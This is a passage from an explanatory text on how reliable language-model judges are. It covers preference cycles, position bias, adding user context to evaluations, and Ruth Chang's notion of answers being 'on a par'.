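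*Who can we trust?* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing earlier studies in which paired comparisons were more stable than separate scores and closer to human judgement. Both findings could be right. Comparing two answers makes small differences easier to notice, which helps when they are relevant to quality but does harm when they are only a matter of tone. A grader who is checking correctness or obedience to instructions therefore has good reason to score answers separately. Direct comparison may be more useful for deciding which of two competent essays reads better.

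### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Paired verdicts can also form cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers that other models had given to the same instructions. They showed the judges each pair in both orders, asked for two verdicts per order, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, depending on which three models it was comparing, and most often when the three were similar in quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent.

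GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, did little better than chance. Three paired comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. In over 96 per cent of cases, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order in which it saw the answers.

These judges are older models, but later tests have found cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes that studies consistently find that cycles are common, and more common in weaker judges. But cycles were rare in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), where a judging model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses and 639 of the 82,160 possible triples, or about 0.8 per cent,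 formed a cycle.

Cycles affect published rankings because some leaderboards compare every model with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 models as the baseline and found that only a fifth of the models kept the same position in every ranking. They recommend comparing all the models with each other and fitting one score to each, which gave a ranking slightly closer to people's preferences. But fitting one score to each model assumes the models have a single order, so the method averages over the cycles without explaining them.

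### Telling an inconsistent judge from value that depends on context

A cycle might mean that an answer's value depends on what the judge compares it with, but more often the judge has probably made a mistake. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge gets each comparison wrong at random with probability *e*. The chance of a cycle is then *e*(1 − *e*), so an error rate of 10 per cent produces cycles 9 per cent of the time. An error rate of 4 to 9 per cent would produce cycles about as often as GPT-4-Turbo does.

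Evaluators can test this explanation by repeating the comparisons. If the judge makes random errors 10 per cent of the time, taking the majority of five independent verdicts on each pair reduces the rate of cycles from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a judge's "flip rate" as the share of repeated verdicts that disagree with the majority, and reports that extra trials help a lot at first, then less and less.

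Repeating a comparison won't expose a judge who always favours the answer shown first, so the evaluator also has to swap the order. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping two statements changed the winner in 37 per cent of cases where the model gave its choice a probability below one half, and in none of the 12,103 cases where it gave its choice more than 95 per cent. So if all three verdicts in a cycle are close calls, the evaluator should suspect the judge first.

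The same checks apply when a third answer seems to change how two others compare. Tripathi and colleagues asked a small Llama model to rank answers A, B and a third, then to rank A and B with a different third answer. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5 per cent of cases when the third answer came last and 17 per cent when it came first. If the value of A and B really depended on the third answer, its position shouldn't matter. The evaluator could estimate how many of the remaining reversals are noise by having the judge rank the original three answers again and counting how often A and B reverse.

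Some cycles survive these checks. Xu and colleagues found a few in cases where none of GPT-4-Turbo's three preferences depended on order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the usual assumption that a model has one hidden ranking and adds random noise to it. The assumption failed for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and biases from prompt wording did not explain why. The paper's alternative is that a model has several hidden rankings.

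Several transitive rankings can combine to produce a stable cycle. Suppose a judge ranks three answers by accuracy a third of the time, giving the order A, B, C. A third of the time it ranks them by brevity, giving B, C, A, and the rest of the time by tone, giving C, A, B. Over repeated trials it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The cycle appears because the judge changes its standard, not because any answer changes in value. The evaluator can check for this by naming one standard and rerunning the comparisons.

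*Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes using cycles to find unreliable verdicts and remove them before training. It acknowledges that this could discard sound preferences when answers are good in different ways, and suggests looking for the same pattern of cycles across many samples. But a recurring pattern could also come from a recurring bias, so, as with the last apple in the basket, anyone who claims that the alternatives matter has to explain why.

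The user usually receives one AI answer and never sees the others, so they can't easily make hers better or worse. But seeing them can make the judge better informed. If answer B warns about a side effect, the judge may notice that answer A doesn't. To test for this, the evaluator can tell the judge about the side effect and have it score A alone. If A's score falls as far as the comparison suggested, B only revealed a fault that A already had. The other answers are more likely to affect an answer's value when the user will see several together. If she asked for three dinner ideas, a second pasta recipe is worth less than it would be by itself.

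### Supplying the user's context

Facts about the user can change the value of an answer more directly. In earlier work, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied questions that leave such facts out (*Contextualized Evaluations*, 2025, first released in 2024). For example, "Is coffee good for you?" has a different best answer for someone who is pregnant or has high blood pressure. Of 3,580 questions they sampled from five common benchmarks, 76 per cent were open-ended.

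Researchers used language models to write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as whether someone baking a pie needs it to be gluten-free. People and language models then compared AI responses to 1,881 queries, with and without these follow-up questions and answers. Judges who had this context agreed with each other more often, by 3 to 10 percentage points, and paid more attention to content and less to style. The added context could also reverse the ranking of two models.

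The reversal doesn't by itself show that the same answers changed in value, because the answers themselves could have changed. Malaviya and colleagues describe it as a difference between the standard test and one in which both the judges and the models being tested received the context. They also ran a version in which only the judges received the context, which better tests whether the value of a fixed answer depends on the user. In that version, they found signs that the models' default answers suited some users, including people from Western cultures and people with high incomes, better than others.

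A grader can account for this kind of dependence without comparing answers, by scoring each one as "this answer, given to a pregnant woman" instead of "this answer".

### When neither answer is better and they are not equal

Even a careful judge with all the relevant facts may find that two answers are good in different ways. One might explain a diagnosis thoroughly, while the other is brief and reassuring. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and a choice between them a "hard choice". In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she accepts that with two lengths or weights, either one is greater or they are equal, but denies that values work this way.

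A small improvement can show whether two answers are equal or on a par. If the two medical answers were equal, correcting a typing error in the brief one would make it better than the thorough one. If it still isn't better, they weren't equal. Giving each answer a score can't represent parity, because two scores are either the same or one is higher. A judge whose only options are A, B and "tie" can't represent it either.

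Chang proposes that AI systems should recognise hard choices and refer them to people. She distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, vagueness and options that can't be compared. In those cases, she thinks, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to toss a coin. In a hard choice, a person can instead "commit" to an option. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's view that committing means putting yourself behind some feature of an option and so making it more valuable. A machine could predict which option someone would commit to, but Chang thinks that without the actual commitment, the machine's values would differ from that person's.

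The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simple versions of such a system. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two candidates who are on a par and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The committee's answer would also shape how the system handles later choices. In grading, a developer might decide that an app for frightened patients should favour brief and reassuring answers, and record this in the app's standard. Another developer could reasonably choose thoroughness, and neither would have misjudged the answers.

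An evaluator can't easily tell when a model judge has found a hard choice. If the judge's verdict changes each time, the answers might be on a par or equal, or the judge might be unreliable. Adding another option may not help, since Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties made GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo more sensitive to order and more likely to produce cycles. The evaluator can try the small improvement, but only after checking that the judge ranks the corrected answer above the original. If it does, and correcting either answer still doesn't settle which is better, she has a reason to ask a person. The wrong-drug case doesn't need these steps, because an answer that could poison the patient is worse than one that sends her to a pharmacist.
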